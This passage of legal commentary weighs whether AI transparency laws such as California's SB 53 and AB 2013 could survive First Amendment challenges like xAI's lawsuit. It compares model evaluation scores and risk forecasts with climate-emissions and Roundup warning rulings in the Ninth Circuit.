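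A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Two supporters of the law xAI is challenging told Transformer they expected California to win, but one, Ben Rashkovich, also worried about the cost and uncertainty of repeated suits.

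### Scores, forecasts and warnings

The best guide to how the Ninth Circuit might treat SB 53 is its 9 November 2026 ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California climate laws. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, the level used in *Central Hudson*. But the court found that the state probably could not make companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Those reports require predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, according to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

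The summaries under SB 53 can contain both measurements and forecasts. Tern's score of 0.78 resembles an emissions figure, because it is a past measurement of the company's own product. The statement that its risk is "acceptably low" resembles a climate-risk report, because it combines a forecast with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. A court could therefore uphold the duty to publish scores and strike down the duty to publish risk assessments. That would be bad for lay readers, who can understand "acceptably low" more easily than a virology score, even if they cannot check either.

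A developer could argue that the score is not "purely factual and uncontroversial" either. Specialists dispute whether some virology tests measure danger at all, and a law that singles out such a score implies that it measures danger. The developer could cite a 2023 case about the weedkiller Roundup. California wanted the product to carry a cancer warning, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement because the science was in dispute, according to Legal Newsline's *California’s ‘ventriloquist’ act has business world on its knee*. An international agency had classified the main ingredient as probably carcinogenic, so a required warning can be struck down even when it has a factual basis.

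California could reply that experts accept that Tern got the score and disagree only about what it means. SB 53 leaves the conclusion to the developer, which can print its own explanation next to the score. The Roundup warning, by contrast, would have put the state's conclusion on the label.

California has the better argument about scores, and a common set of tests would probably strengthen it. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares a summary of training data to an ingredient label. A test score is more like the calorie count on a food packet, which looks like a fact partly because companies have to measure it in a standard way. The emissions law also requires a standard method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The developer has the better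 argument against a compulsory forecast, and an even better one against a state-written warning such as "this model could help terrorists". Simple, prominent warnings of that kind might reach more users than a virology score, but they are the most likely to fail in court.

Users' inability to interpret disclosures creates another legal problem. Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he left open the possibility that a trial would show the summaries to be of little use for important decisions, and noted that consumer curiosity alone does not usually justify compelling speech. A developer challenging SB 53 could similarly argue that its required disclosures are of little use, citing evidence that hardly anybody reads disclosures and that most people could not interpret a virology score.

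California could answer that the reports are for specialists and policymakers. That would strengthen its case that they are useful but weaken its case that they are commercial speech, which is supposed to inform people about a transaction. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of AB 2013, argues that transparency laws help users decide as "both consumers and citizens", but helping them decide as citizens is harder to fit into commercial speech. California's safest answer is probably to point to business customers and investors, who take part in transactions and can hire specialists to read the results. Investors were a sufficient audience for the emissions figures in *Sanchez*. The same argument might even support a duty to report on internal models, which have no customers.

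States could still act if courts struck down parts of these laws. *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow*, in the National Law Review, points out that the law can require a company's board to know things that the government cannot make the company say. A duty to test might therefore survive even if a duty to publish did not, and a ban on misleading customers might survive too. The court in *Sanchez* also noted that California could have regulated emissions directly. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the ban in the vetoed SB 1047.
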